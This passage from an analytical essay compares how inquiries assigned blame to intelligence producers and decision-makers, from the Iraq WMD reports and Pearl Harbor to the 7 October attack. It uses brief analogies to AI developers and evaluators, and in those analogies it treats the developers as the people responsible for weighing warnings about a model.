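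The intelligence agencies did better on Iraq's supposed partnership with al-Qaida. The committee found in 2004 that they had judged the contacts between the two correctly (NNBW, *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*). Gertz (2008) reproduces the 2008 conclusions on how officials used that judgement, in *CNN, Fox News falsely suggested Senate report finding Bush administration “misled Americans”*. The intelligence supported officials' statements that contacts had taken place, but officials also gave the impression of a working partnership, which the agencies had dismissed.

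The committee's harshest finding was that the available intelligence contradicted the claim that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons to attack the United States. It reached this finding on no other claim. The October estimate had judged him unwilling to attack the United States at that time, partly because he feared strengthening the American case for war. Most assessments added that he might act differently if he thought an invasion was imminent.

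| Claim | Did the evidence support the agencies? | Did the agencies support the officials? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical weapons | Only as a suspicion | Largely | Producers' |
| Iraq was making chemical weapons | No; analysts inferred it from shipments | Only with doubts until October 2002, then fully | Consumers' before the estimate, producers' after it |
| Iraq and al-Qaida were partners | Yes, in rejecting a partnership | No | Consumers' |

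An inquiry's verdict can depend heavily on how it compares public statements with the intelligence, as Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003 shows. In 2004 the committee found no significant difference between the speech's passages on terrorism and earlier CIA assessments. CIA analysts had checked those passages. Yet in 2008 the committee said that Powell and the President had wrongly suggested that Iraq had a partnership with al-Qaeda or had given it weapons training.

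Two differences probably explain this. The first report checked how Powell had portrayed particular pieces of intelligence, while the second also considered what officials' statements implied. The second report also took account of doubts outside the CIA, including the DIA's repeated questions about the main source for the training claim. An investigator comparing a developer's system card with its test results would likewise have to choose between checking each sentence and judging the overall impression.

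Some of the committee's verdicts had two parts, which made them easy to misuse. The committee found officials' statements about a revived nuclear programme "generally substantiated", and they matched the majority view in the October estimate. But officials had left out the disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought no such programme was under way, and the Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for nuclear use. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008) highlighted these omissions. A Washington Post columnist quoted only the "generally substantiated" finding, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained.

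### The minority's objections

The committee approved the 2008 report by ten votes to five, with two Republicans in favour. Four other Republicans objected in a dissent that the majority had refused to examine statements by the Clinton administration, and they listed similar claims by Democrats in Congress. Rockefeller himself had said in 2002 that there was "unmistakable evidence" that Saddam was working aggressively to develop nuclear weapons.

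Rockefeller replied that the President and his advisers were the ones pushing for an invasion, and that members of Congress saw less intelligence. For example, they did not receive the President's daily briefing. His reply justifies holding the administration to a higher standard. But the Democrats' statements are still useful evidence about the agencies that produced the intelligence. If senators who had no part in the administration's campaign read the estimate and became just as certain, the estimate was probably misleading.

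According to Crail, the dissenters also complained that the committee gave officials no chance to respond. An official might have relied on a source that the committee never considered. In its conclusion on post-war Iraq, the committee acknowledged that policymakers had many other sources of information but said that examining them was beyond its scope.

Power Line, a conservative blog, pointed out that the committee faulted some officials for omitting dissents that the agencies did not publish until the October estimate. But the State Department's intelligence bureau was already disputing the nuclear claim in August 2002, so the doubt existed when Cheney said that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons. Whether that doubt was "available" depends on whether the word means that it existed somewhere in the government or that it had reached Cheney. The first meaning is easier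 to check, but the second is fairer when judging a person.

The Senate Intelligence Committee also missed what briefers told officials in person, because it relied on finished reports. The White House had refused to give it the President's daily briefs for its 2004 inquiry, and the committee said that without them it couldn't fully determine whether the agencies' judgements had reached policymakers properly. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which Bush set up in 2004, saw some of these briefs and found them more alarmist than the October estimate. A statement that went beyond the estimate may therefore have matched what the agencies told the President, in which case the error was at least partly theirs.

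### What other inquiries could examine

Three other inquiries covered much of the same ground with different powers. In Britain, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004, and Sir John Chilcot led a much longer inquiry that reported in 2016. In the United States, the Silberman-Robb Commission reported in March 2005.

| | Butler | Silberman-Robb | Chilcot |
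|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check British intelligence on Iraq's weapons and how the government used it | Explain why US agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons | Examine Britain's part in the war and its aftermath |
| Access | Intelligence reports and government papers; private hearings | Classified files, including some of the President's daily briefs | Secret papers, including Tony Blair's notes to Bush; more than 150 witnesses |
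| Outside its scope | The political decision to go to war | How policymakers used the intelligence | Whether the war was legal |
| On the producers | Weak checks on sources, but no deliberate distortion | Wrong in almost all their judgements | Flawed assessments that went unchallenged |
| On the consumers | A public dossier that stretched the intelligence to its limits and left out warnings about its weakness | No finding on use; no evidence that they pressured analysts into changing judgements | Presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify |

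The Silberman-Robb Commission found the US intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its prewar judgments", as Crail reports. The commission judged the agencies harshly but did not address how policymakers used the intelligence, which reflects its mandate as much as the evidence. The Senate committee's first report was similarly limited because it put off the question of public statements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) criticized that report for telling less than half the story.

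Politicians could still use these limited inquiries in their own defence. In November 2005 Bush answered his critics by pointing out that a bipartisan Senate investigation had found no political pressure on analysts. Neither of the two bipartisan investigations up to then was assigned to determine whether officials had exaggerated the threat in public, LAist notes, so neither could clear officials of having done so.

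Chilcot's inquiry came closest to making both of the Senate's comparisons in one place. Its section on *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2016) covers both the strength of the evidence behind the British assessments and ministers' use of those assessments in making policy and in public. The inquiry could therefore identify more than one error behind the same claim. Blair expressed more certainty than the intelligence justified, and the senior officials who oversaw the assessments should have told him that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot said that only a properly constituted court could decide whether the war was legal.

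### When consumers put pressure on producers

Both Senate comparisons assume that the agencies reached their conclusions independently. If officials pressed analysts for a particular answer and then repeated it in public, the officials' statements would match the intelligence, and only the analysts would appear to have made a mistake. Intelligence scholars call this interference politicisation.

In 2004, the committee looked for signs of political pressure and found no evidence that it had changed anyone's judgement. According to the Congressional Record (2004), the committee thought analysts should expect difficult and repeated questions about threats. It also found no evidence that Cheney's visits to the CIA had put pressure on analysts.

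The Senate Intelligence Committee's evidence about al-Qaida was more mixed. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had interviewed about 24 people after a complaint over a June 2002 paper on Iraq's links to the group. About half a dozen mentioned pressure from the administration, and several others implied it. But everyone he asked denied having been pushed towards a conclusion they were uncomfortable with. Some analysts thought the repeated questions were useful because they led to information that analysts had missed. The committee concluded that fear of missing another attack like that of 11 September had made analysts bolder. The June paper stated that it was "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections.

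Some Democrats on the committee gave more weight to the complaints. Their additional views, quoted in the Congressional Record, cite the ombudsman's description of "hammering" by the administration and the "repetitive tasking" that CIA director George Tenet acknowledged.

Interviews are a weak way to detect politicisation. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) quotes the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, who noted that few analysts would admit that politics had shaped their work. Pillar also thought successful politicisation was nearly always subtle. Analysts may soften a report to avoid giving leaders unwelcome news, without anyone telling them to.

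Prados instead compared versions of a white paper on Iraq's weapons that the CIA published in October 2002. The paper was supposedly a public summary of that month's estimate, but he found a draft from July, before Congress had asked for the estimate. Every change between the draft and the final version made the case against Iraq stronger, and the changes closely matched comments from the Pentagon's policy office. The match does not prove that the office dictated the changes, but it is better evidence than analysts' own accounts of whether they gave in.

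The committee had less success when it tried to compare drafts. In August 2002 two Pentagon policy staffers attended a meeting where analysts were revising another paper on Iraq and terrorism. Participants told the committee that the visitors had not changed their judgements. But nobody had recorded who suggested which changes, and Tenet refused to hand over a draft, so the committee had to rely on participants' memories.

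Pressure from the Bush administration cannot explain all of the agencies' mistakes. The CIA reported in August 1996, more than four years before Bush took office, that Iraq was hiding a small chemical stockpile. Pressure might explain why the agencies became much more certain in 2002, although the shipments at al Musayyib and the short deadline also contributed. Officials pushed hard on al-Qaida too, but the agencies still refused to endorse the claim that it had a partnership with Iraq. Rockefeller says that the Pentagon's policy office tried to influence the CIA's analysis and, when that failed, wrote its own.

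If an inquiry finds that pressure changed an assessment, it should record two errors. The official who demanded a particular answer made a consumer error, and the analyst who supplied it without enough evidence made a producer error. The pressure may reduce the analyst's share of the blame, but the assessment is still unsound.

### Would accurate intelligence have prevented the war?

Jervis also asked whether accurate intelligence would have changed the decision for war. "Accurate" could mean the less certain estimate that he thought better analysis would have produced, perhaps that Iraq had probably kept some chemical weapons but that nobody knew whether it was making more. It could also mean the truth, which was that Iraq had no stockpiles.

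A more cautious estimate would probably not have changed Bush's mind. The CIA was drafting its white paper by July 2002, and Cheney was making the public case against Iraq in August. The October estimate was written only because senators asked for it. A report that Iraq "probably" had chemical weapons would not have weakened the administration's argument much, because the administration also warned about what Saddam might do in the future.

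The UN inspections then partly tested whether accurate intelligence would have changed the decision to invade. Crail reports that inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites between November 2002 and February 2003. Their leaders told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of chemical or biological stockpiles or of a revived nuclear programme. Neither the agencies nor the administration seems to have reassessed the October estimate, and the invasion went ahead in March. This suggests that contrary evidence had little influence. But the CIA had rejected the nuclear inspectors' conclusion about the aluminium tubes and suggested that Iraq was fooling them. The inspections therefore don't show how Bush would have reacted if his own agencies had told him that the weapons were gone.

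Bush and Blair both said later that they would still have wanted to remove Saddam had they known he had no stockpiles. They had an obvious reason to say so, since otherwise they would have had to admit the war was a mistake.

According to NNBW, Rockefeller said in 2004 that Congress would not have authorised the war if it had known the truth. He had voted for the war himself, so he too had a reason to blame what he had been told. Wyden argued in *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* that accurate intelligence showing only a marginal threat was available well before the invasion. If so, the administration and Congress already had some of the information they needed and did not act on it.

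The counterfactual test can therefore give different answers for the two decisions. The analysts' errors made no difference to Bush's choice if he would have sought war even with a cautious estimate, but they did affect Congress's vote if such an estimate would have led it to refuse. Officials' exaggerations about al-Qaida may also have affected the vote, and correcting the weapons estimate would not have removed them.

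## What do cases of unheeded warning show?

The Iraq inquiries concerned a threat that intelligence agencies had overstated. Inquiries into surprise attacks usually face the opposite problem, in which the danger was real and the people who were warned did too little. To divide the blame, investigators need to know how the warning was worded, who received it and what they did next.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

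On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, the head of the Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, sent his Pacific commanders a message that began "This despatch is to be considered a war warning". He said he expected an aggressive move by Japan within days. *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)* (Chief of Naval Operations, 1941), which contains the message, lists the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. Stark did not mention Hawaii. An earlier alert (Chief of Naval Operations, 1941) had allowed for a surprise move "in any direction" but listed only the Philippines and Guam.

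Both commanders in Hawaii saw the Navy's war warning of November 27th. Admiral Husband Kimmel led the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the troops defending the harbour. Kimmel had a paraphrase of the warning delivered to Short, according to testimony by Kimmel's intelligence officer in *The War Warning of November 27th*. Short also received an Army message that day, which *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces alongside the Navy's. The Army told him that hostile action was possible at any moment, but also that he must not alarm civilians.

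Kimmel took precautions against submarines but did not send aircraft on long-range searches around the islands. Short put his troops on guard against sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that fewer men were needed to guard them. He reported this to Washington, and nobody there told him it wasn't enough. On 7 December Japanese aircraft killed about 2,400 Americans.

The first inquiry, under Justice Owen Roberts, accused both commanders of dereliction of duty in January 1942. Its members knew little about the Japanese diplomatic messages that Washington had been decoding. Later inquiries saw more of this material and moved some of the blame to Washington. The Army Pearl Harbor Board concluded that government departments there had "a reasonably complete disclosure of the Japanese plans and intentions". Kimmel learned about relations with Japan mainly from Stark's messages, according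 to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in Pearl Harbor the warships lay. Washington decoded this message but never sent it to Kimmel or Short. In 1946 a joint committee of Congress decided that the two commanders had made errors of judgement but had not been derelict, and criticised the War and Navy departments as well.

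Washington was in the middle of the chain, much as a developer is between an evaluator and a deployer. It used the codebreakers' work and issued the warnings that Hawaii relied on. As the producer of those warnings, Washington erred by withholding Tokyo's request and failing to correct Short, which reduces Short's share of the blame but doesn't remove it. According to *Critical Period*, part of the Army board's findings, the best military minds in Hawaii had treated an all-out air attack as the danger to plan for, and Short accepted that he should have prepared for the worst. The board also found a "startling" contrast between what officials wrote about such an attack beforehand and what they wrote afterwards, which is a good reason to trust dated documents over memories.

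Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with the research organisation RAND, gave a different explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called a clue that points to a particular danger a "signal", and the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it "noise". In her view the Americans had plenty of signals, but could not tell them from the noise until the attack showed which clues had mattered. Some of the noise was accurate information about other attacks. Evidence that Japanese forces were heading south drew attention away from Hawaii, and Japan did strike the Philippines, Thailand and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor. Officials in Washington also sent contradictory messages. In October the Navy warned that hostilities were possible, and four days later the Army told Short that it expected no abrupt change in Japanese policy.

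Wohlstetter's account weakens the Army board's claim about what Washington knew. No decoded message stated that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, and the board was writing in hindsight.

A better warning would probably have reduced the losses without preventing the attack. An Army radar station detected the aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due that morning. On a full alert he would have had more reason to check, and gun crews would have been at their posts.

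### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The war killed 2,656 Israelis, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. In April 1974, a five-member commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, reported on the warnings that came before the attack.

Israel's military intelligence had received many reports of a coming attack and could see enemy forces massing on an unprecedented scale. Its analysts decided that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria was defending itself. The Agranat Commission (1974) traced this mistake to the theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. On 5 October the analysts still considered war a "low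 probability", or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning the head of military intelligence, Major-General Eli Zeira, reported that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

The commission placed the main responsibility on Zeira and his head of research. Besides misjudging the evidence, Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves, and the army had based its defence plans on it. The commission found no grounds for that promise. It also criticised him for not using other available means of gathering information.

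The chief of staff, Lieutenant-General David Elazar, had relied on Zeira's assessment, but the commission held him personally responsible too. It thought he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, based on the data he had, and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

The commission judged Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and Prime Minister Golda Meir much less harshly. It asked what conduct was reasonable for a defence minister and decided that Dayan did not have to order more precautions than his generals had recommended. JTA's *Agranat Recommendations Released* reported that he was cleared because he had acted on information from Elazar and Zeira. The commission praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack.

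The commission therefore judged Elazar by the evidence but Dayan by the advice he was given, although both had received the same assessment. It reasoned that nobody had ever made the defence minister a "Super Chief of Staff" who directed the army's operations. That would be more persuasive if Dayan had had no military background, but he had been chief of staff himself in the 1950s.

Many Israelis rejected the result. The press accused the commission of failing to weigh the political leaders' responsibility, and some people saw Elazar as a scapegoat, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*. A later article on the website Madan complained that the commission, which the cabinet had set up, advised the cabinet to spare itself. In fact the commission had examined only the ministers' direct responsibility, and explicitly left open whether they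 should answer to parliament for the failure. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* shows that ministers argued over that question in cabinet. Meir announced her government's resignation nine days after the report came out.

Elazar maintained that he would have mobilised sooner if he had received more of the information, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Part of the problem was that only one organisation in Israel assessed intelligence, so neither the army nor the cabinet had a second opinion to compare with Zeira's. The commission described this error but did not blame any minister for it, though governments had accepted the arrangement for years. An AI developer that relies on a single test team takes a similar risk, and it may bear some responsibility for an error that another team would have caught.

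### Yugoslavia, 1990

Sometimes analysts give a clear and correct warning, and no one acts on it. In October 1990 US intelligence agencies wrote that "Yugoslavia will cease to function as a federal state within one year" and would probably dissolve within two. They expected the break-up to be violent, and no agency dissented. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and several years of war followed.

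*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study for the CIA's history centre, examined why the estimate had no apparent effect on US policy. The analysts expected fighting in Kosovo that did not break out then, thought the descent into civil war would be slower, and said too little about Bosnia. But their main forecast was correct, and it reached officials who had the authority to act on it.

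Those officials were also dealing with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August and the breakup of the Soviet Union. Dennis Ross, the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled that it was very hard to interest Secretary of State James Baker in Yugoslavia. James Dobbins, a senior State Department official, thought the long notice had made matters worse, because it was easy to put off dealing with a disaster that was a year away.

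Some recipients also knew the country well, and Treverton and Miles suspect this made them harder to convince. National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft and Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger had both served in Belgrade and had seen Yugoslavia muddle through before. CIA director Robert Gates, who had also studied the region, thought instead that their knowledge had made them pessimistic about whether outsiders could fix anything.

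The estimate gave them little reason to think otherwise. It concluded that the United States could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity, and it did not discuss how the United States might manage a break-up or what its interests were. David Gompert of the National Security Council said that the estimate confirmed what he already knew, when he needed a course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible". Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who commissioned it, thought this criticism was unfair. He said that the estimate's function was not to recommend policy, and that adding options would probably have lost it the agencies' unanimous support.

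No official inquiry divided the blame, and there may not have been much to divide. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, accepted that the conflict was a tragedy but thought the region was not strategically vital enough to justify military intervention. That policy is open to criticism, but it was not a misreading of the estimate, and a more accurate or better-written warning would probably not have changed it. Among readers of the estimate, the clearest error was made by officials who, by van Heuven's account, dismissed the forecast as overblown, although he was hardly a neutral witness.

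### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The al-Qaida attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, could examine the use of intelligence more closely than the Senate committee on Iraq. Priess (2021) points out in *Afghanistan, Policy Choices, and Claims of Intelligence Failure* that the commission had access to two presidents' daily intelligence briefs. It published two articles from them.

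A CIA briefing for President George W. Bush, dated 6 August 2001, was headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It said that al-Qaida's leader had wanted to attack inside the country since 1997, and that the FBI had seen activity consistent with preparations for hijackings. It gave no date or target and did not suggest that hijackers would fly aircraft into buildings. This was strategic warning, which identifies an enemy and a general danger. Tactical warning would have told officials where, when or how to stop the attack.

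Other parts of the government had some tactical details, but nobody connected them in time. The CIA knew in early 2000 that two al-Qaida members, who later took part in the attacks, might enter the United States, but did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested checking flying schools for extremists, and in August the FBI and immigration officers detained a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui.

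The commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and said it did not aim to blame individuals. It criticized the agencies for producing no full national estimate of the terrorist threat between 1998 and 2001. Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, disputed the importance of this in *The 9/11 Terrorist Attacks: A Failure of Policy Not Strategic Intelligence Analysis* (2011). He asked what an estimate would have changed. In his view, senior officials already understood that al-Qaida was dangerous, so another paper on the threat would have made little difference. He argued that they were unwilling to take action that required sacrifices before an attack on the scale of September 2001.

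Marrin's argument is convincing about strategic analysis. The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an al-Qaida attack in the United States again between the August brief and the attacks. But Marrin's argument does not clear the agencies as a whole, because the watchlist delay was a failure to pass on information that no presidential decision caused. Without that delay, investigators might have found the two men. The evidence therefore supports the view that intelligence producers erred over tactical detail and consumers erred over strategic warning. It is uncertain whether correcting either error alone would have stopped the attacks.

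### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israel had detailed information about how Hamas might attack. Its domestic security agency, Shin Bet, learned of an invasion plan as early as 2018 but did not think it realistic, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). The army later had a Hamas plan, which became known as "Jericho Wall", to launch a surprise attack on the army division around Gaza and take hostages (DW). On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies did both, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

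At least one senior officer took the plan seriously. Ynet reports that at a General Staff meeting in July 2022, the head of the operations division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered preparations for a war based on it, but no action followed. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff six months after that meeting, heard of the plan only two weeks into the war.

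The army published its own findings in February 2025. Its officers had assumed that Hamas did not want a large war and preferred to govern Gaza, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). A military official spoke of a "complete failure" to prevent the assault (Sasipornkarn, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, 2025). As in 1973, analysts had interpreted the evidence to fit a theory about what the enemy wanted.

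A panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded that intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" (JNS, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). The six causes it listed included the failure to engage with Jericho Wall and poor decisions the night before the attack (Israel National News). It also decided that five of the army's inquiries needed to be redone (Bob, *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*). In November 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). He also appointed another panel to examine how the army had handled Hamas's attack plans (The Times of Israel, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*). In July 2026 its head,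 Roni Numa, blamed a reliance on technology (Israel National News, 2026, *October 7th massacre*).

All of these investigators worked for the army, so they could judge the producers and the commanders but not the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. What he knew is still disputed. In October 2026 he published a 55-page account of the events. In *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, Bergman and Robovitch (2026) reply that Jericho Wall did reach him. According to the original documents in ynet's *The Lines Netanyahu Omitted* (2026), the head of Shin Bet warned in September 2023 that the security situation was grave and that fighting might break out on several fronts at once, while Netanyahu set calm as the goal. Avraham (2026), in *The Unpublished Warnings*, adds letters from Halevi and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant.

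The September warning matters less than it might appear to, because it described a general danger on several fronts, not a Hamas invasion from Gaza. A leader could take it seriously without reinforcing that border. The case against Netanyahu is stronger if he saw Jericho Wall, though it would still depend on how likely his advisers told him such an attack was. Newspaper reports can't settle these questions, but an inquiry with the power to summon witnesses and documents might.

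Israel has not yet set one up. Netanyahu's opponents want a state commission. The president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of such a commission, which can summon witnesses and make recommendations about individuals. Netanyahu preferred a panel appointed by politicians. In July 2026 his coalition's bill for a six-member committee passed its first reading (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). Later that month the government told the High Court that it had run out of time to finish the law, and asked the judges not to rule on an election issue (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it ‘didn’t have time’*).

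Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority in the election of 27 October 2026. On 25 November the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for a state commission of inquiry. The bill must pass three more readings. The commission would have five members and cover August 2014 to January 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. It would have to publish an interim report within a year of being established, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). Netanyahu's party, Likud, disputes the proposed scope and membership, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026). Other critics object to investigating soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset panel advances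 bill for October 7 state commission of inquiry*.

Critics of the government say in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) that the longer Israel waits to investigate, the more likely it is that evidence will be lost and testimony confused. By contrast, the Agranat commission began work within weeks of the 1973 war and reported in under five months.

### Do specific warnings to receptive leaders work?

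Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that preventing an attack takes both intelligence specific enough to act on and decision makers who are receptive to it. He disagreed with Wohlstetter's view that the necessary signals are usually present but buried in noise. Dahl argued that general warnings are common and achieve little, while the precise intelligence that could stop an attack is often missing.

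Dahl compared failures with successes, including one six months after Pearl Harbor. US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii concluded that Japan's next target, which its messages called "AF", was the island of Midway. To check, they had the Midway base report by radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, trusted the codebreakers' work, although some officials in Washington had doubted it. He had his carriers waiting, and they sank four Japanese carriers.

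| Case | How specific was the warning? | Were the recipients receptive? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | War within days, but no mention of Hawaii | They expected war, but elsewhere | Guarded against sabotage and submarines |
| Midway, 1942 | Place and approximate date | Yes | Ambushed the attackers |
| Israel, up to 5 October 1973 | Massed armies, but an official forecast of "low probability" | No | Did not call up the reserves |
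| Israel, morning of 6 October 1973 | Day and hour, though four hours out | Yes | Mobilised fully, but too late |
| Yugoslavia, 1990 | Outcome and rough dates | Not at senior level | Nothing that changed the outcome |
| United States, 2001 | Enemy and aim, but no place or date | Partly; many expected an attack abroad | Little inside the country |
| Israel, 2023 | Method, but no date | Mostly not | Issued no effective alert |

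The cases fit Dahl's explanation fairly well, and the two mornings in Israel are the best evidence for it. The same leaders who had done too little on 5 October ordered full mobilisation once Zeira gave them a day and an hour. But they had too little time to carry it out properly, so timing matters as well. Warnings often become specific only when little time is left to act. In Yugoslavia the analysts were both early and fairly specific, but the recipients used the extra time to postpone the problem.

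The explanation is weaker on receptiveness. If the only evidence that leaders were unreceptive is that they did not act, no case could disprove the explanation. An investigator needs separate evidence from before the event, such as how the leaders had treated earlier warnings or what they had told their staff to worry about. There is some evidence of this kind for the 1990 case, because US officials had publicly committed themselves to Yugoslav unity.

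The army's failure to act on Finkelman's July 2022 order is harder for Dahl to explain. Finkelman had a specific plan of attack and was receptive enough to order preparations for it. Dahl could reply that Finkelman was not the final decision maker. Even so, a warning can fail after someone has accepted it, and an inquiry that stops at officials' agreement to act would miss that failure.

### Did leaders simply have too many warnings?

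Leaders can reasonably reply to all of these inquiries that they receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and that an inquiry picks out the one that came true. Kimmel's officers had dealt with many false reports of submarines, so when a destroyer reported attacking a submarine outside Pearl Harbor about an hour before the air raid, he waited for confirmation. US analysts had worried for decades that Yugoslavia might not outlive its ruler, Tito, but it still existed ten years after he died in 1980. Elazar had also raised an alarm in May 1973 and been wrong.

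The reply is strongest when the response is expensive. Suppose that one warning in 50 comes true. A leader should then take a precaution only if it costs less than a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent. Spreading out aircraft or asking a second team to check an assessment would often meet that test, but calling up an entire army for every such warning would not. An investigator should therefore ask which cheap steps the recipient left out before asking why the recipient did not take the expensive one.

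Counting the other warnings also helps, though the count needs careful interpretation. Bush's daily briefs contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Laden between January and 10 September 2001, which explains why no single article stood out. But the articles all concerned the same enemy rather than unrelated threats, so their number was itself a reason to ask what the government was doing at home.

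Some of these warnings also stood out at the time, not only in hindsight. Before the attack, Stark called his message a "war warning" to set it apart from earlier alerts. In 1973, Israel's analysts saw a build-up larger than any they had previously dismissed as an exercise. Finkelman picked out Jericho Wall 14 months before Hamas attacked. The volume of other warnings is a much weaker excuse for failing to act on one that people marked as unusual at the time.

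## What should the giver and the receiver of a warning each be held to?

The Agranat commission judged Israel's chief of staff by the evidence but its defence minister only by the advice he received. Other inquiries chose other standards, often without explaining them. Ikani and colleagues tried to set out a standard for any foreign policy surprise, whether a sudden attack or a slow crisis. They based it on case studies that drew on more than 170 interviews and covered six crises, including the Rwandan genocide and Russia's seizure of Crimea.

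### Six criteria

People who give warnings should be judged on whether their warnings are accurate, timely and convincing. A warning is accurate if it correctly judges the parts of a threat that matter. An inquiry should look beyond accuracy, because analysts can be right by luck, for example when overestimating one risk offsets underestimating another.

Analysts who wait for more evidence usually judge more accurately, but their warning may arrive too late to act on because some responses take a long time to prepare. Few governments, for example, keep peacekeepers or election monitors on standby.

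People who give warnings have to write so that a busy reader is likely to understand and believe them. That takes clear wording, a sensible length and enough detail to act on. They shouldn't exaggerate to be believed, as CIA director George Tenet did when he told President Bush that the case on Iraq's weapons was a "slam dunk".

Decision-makers are responsible for paying due attention, being open to unwelcome claims, and accepting sound analysis. They always receive more analysis than they can absorb, and Ikani and colleagues partly excuse them for dealing first with a crisis that has already begun. They have less excuse if they asked for the assessment, heard it from a personal briefer, or knew that analysts across the government agreed with it.

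Some leaders are much more open to differing views than others. Javier Solana, a former head of EU foreign policy, sought out views that differed from his own. Other leaders use close advisers to filter out such views, or they intimidate the people who hold them.

Accepting a warning means agreeing about what is likely to happen, and leaders remain free to decide what to do about it. They have good reason to reject an analysis if the source is biased, or if they know the country better than the analysts do, though politicians tend to overrate their own knowledge. Laziness, wishful thinking and reluctance to admit an earlier mistake are not good reasons.

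An AI developer has a weaker claim than a government to decide freely what to do about a warning it believes. Unlike a government, it was not elected to choose between risks, and much of the risk it accepts falls on other people. A developer that believes a warning and releases the model anyway therefore still has to justify its threshold for acting on a warning.

### What softens or hardens the judgement

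Before judging anyone, Ikani and colleagues want investigators to establish who was surprised, how strongly, and by which features of the event. People's recollections are a poor guide, because analysts may play down their surprise to avoid suggesting that they failed, while leaders may exaggerate theirs to excuse their inaction. A sudden shift of staff and attention just after the event is better evidence of surprise.

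Three factors then raise or lower what an investigator should expect:

- **Difficulty of the case.** Events are harder to foresee if they break with the past, move fast or involve deception. In Crimea, Russia used soldiers without insignia and denied that they were Russian.
- **Existing capacity.** Analysts need expertise and access to information. After the Ukraine crisis, many European countries complained that they had lost most of their Russia experts since the Cold War.
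- **Political conditions.** A change of government or another crisis can distract everyone. The Ukraine crisis began while European leaders were still dealing with the eurozone's troubles.

Lack of capacity is sometimes itself a fault. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said the agency had missed the Arab uprisings partly because it relied on a few of the region's strong leaders to explain public opinion. The CIA could have developed other sources. If an AI evaluator lacked a specialist it needed, an investigator should likewise ask who was responsible.

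The framework does not weight these factors, and almost any organisation can cite some distraction as an excuse. Ikani and colleagues limit that excuse by expecting governments to reserve some capacity for distant threats. For a developer, the source of the pressure also matters. A launch date the company set itself is a weaker excuse than an emergency it did not create.

### The Arab uprisings and Ukraine

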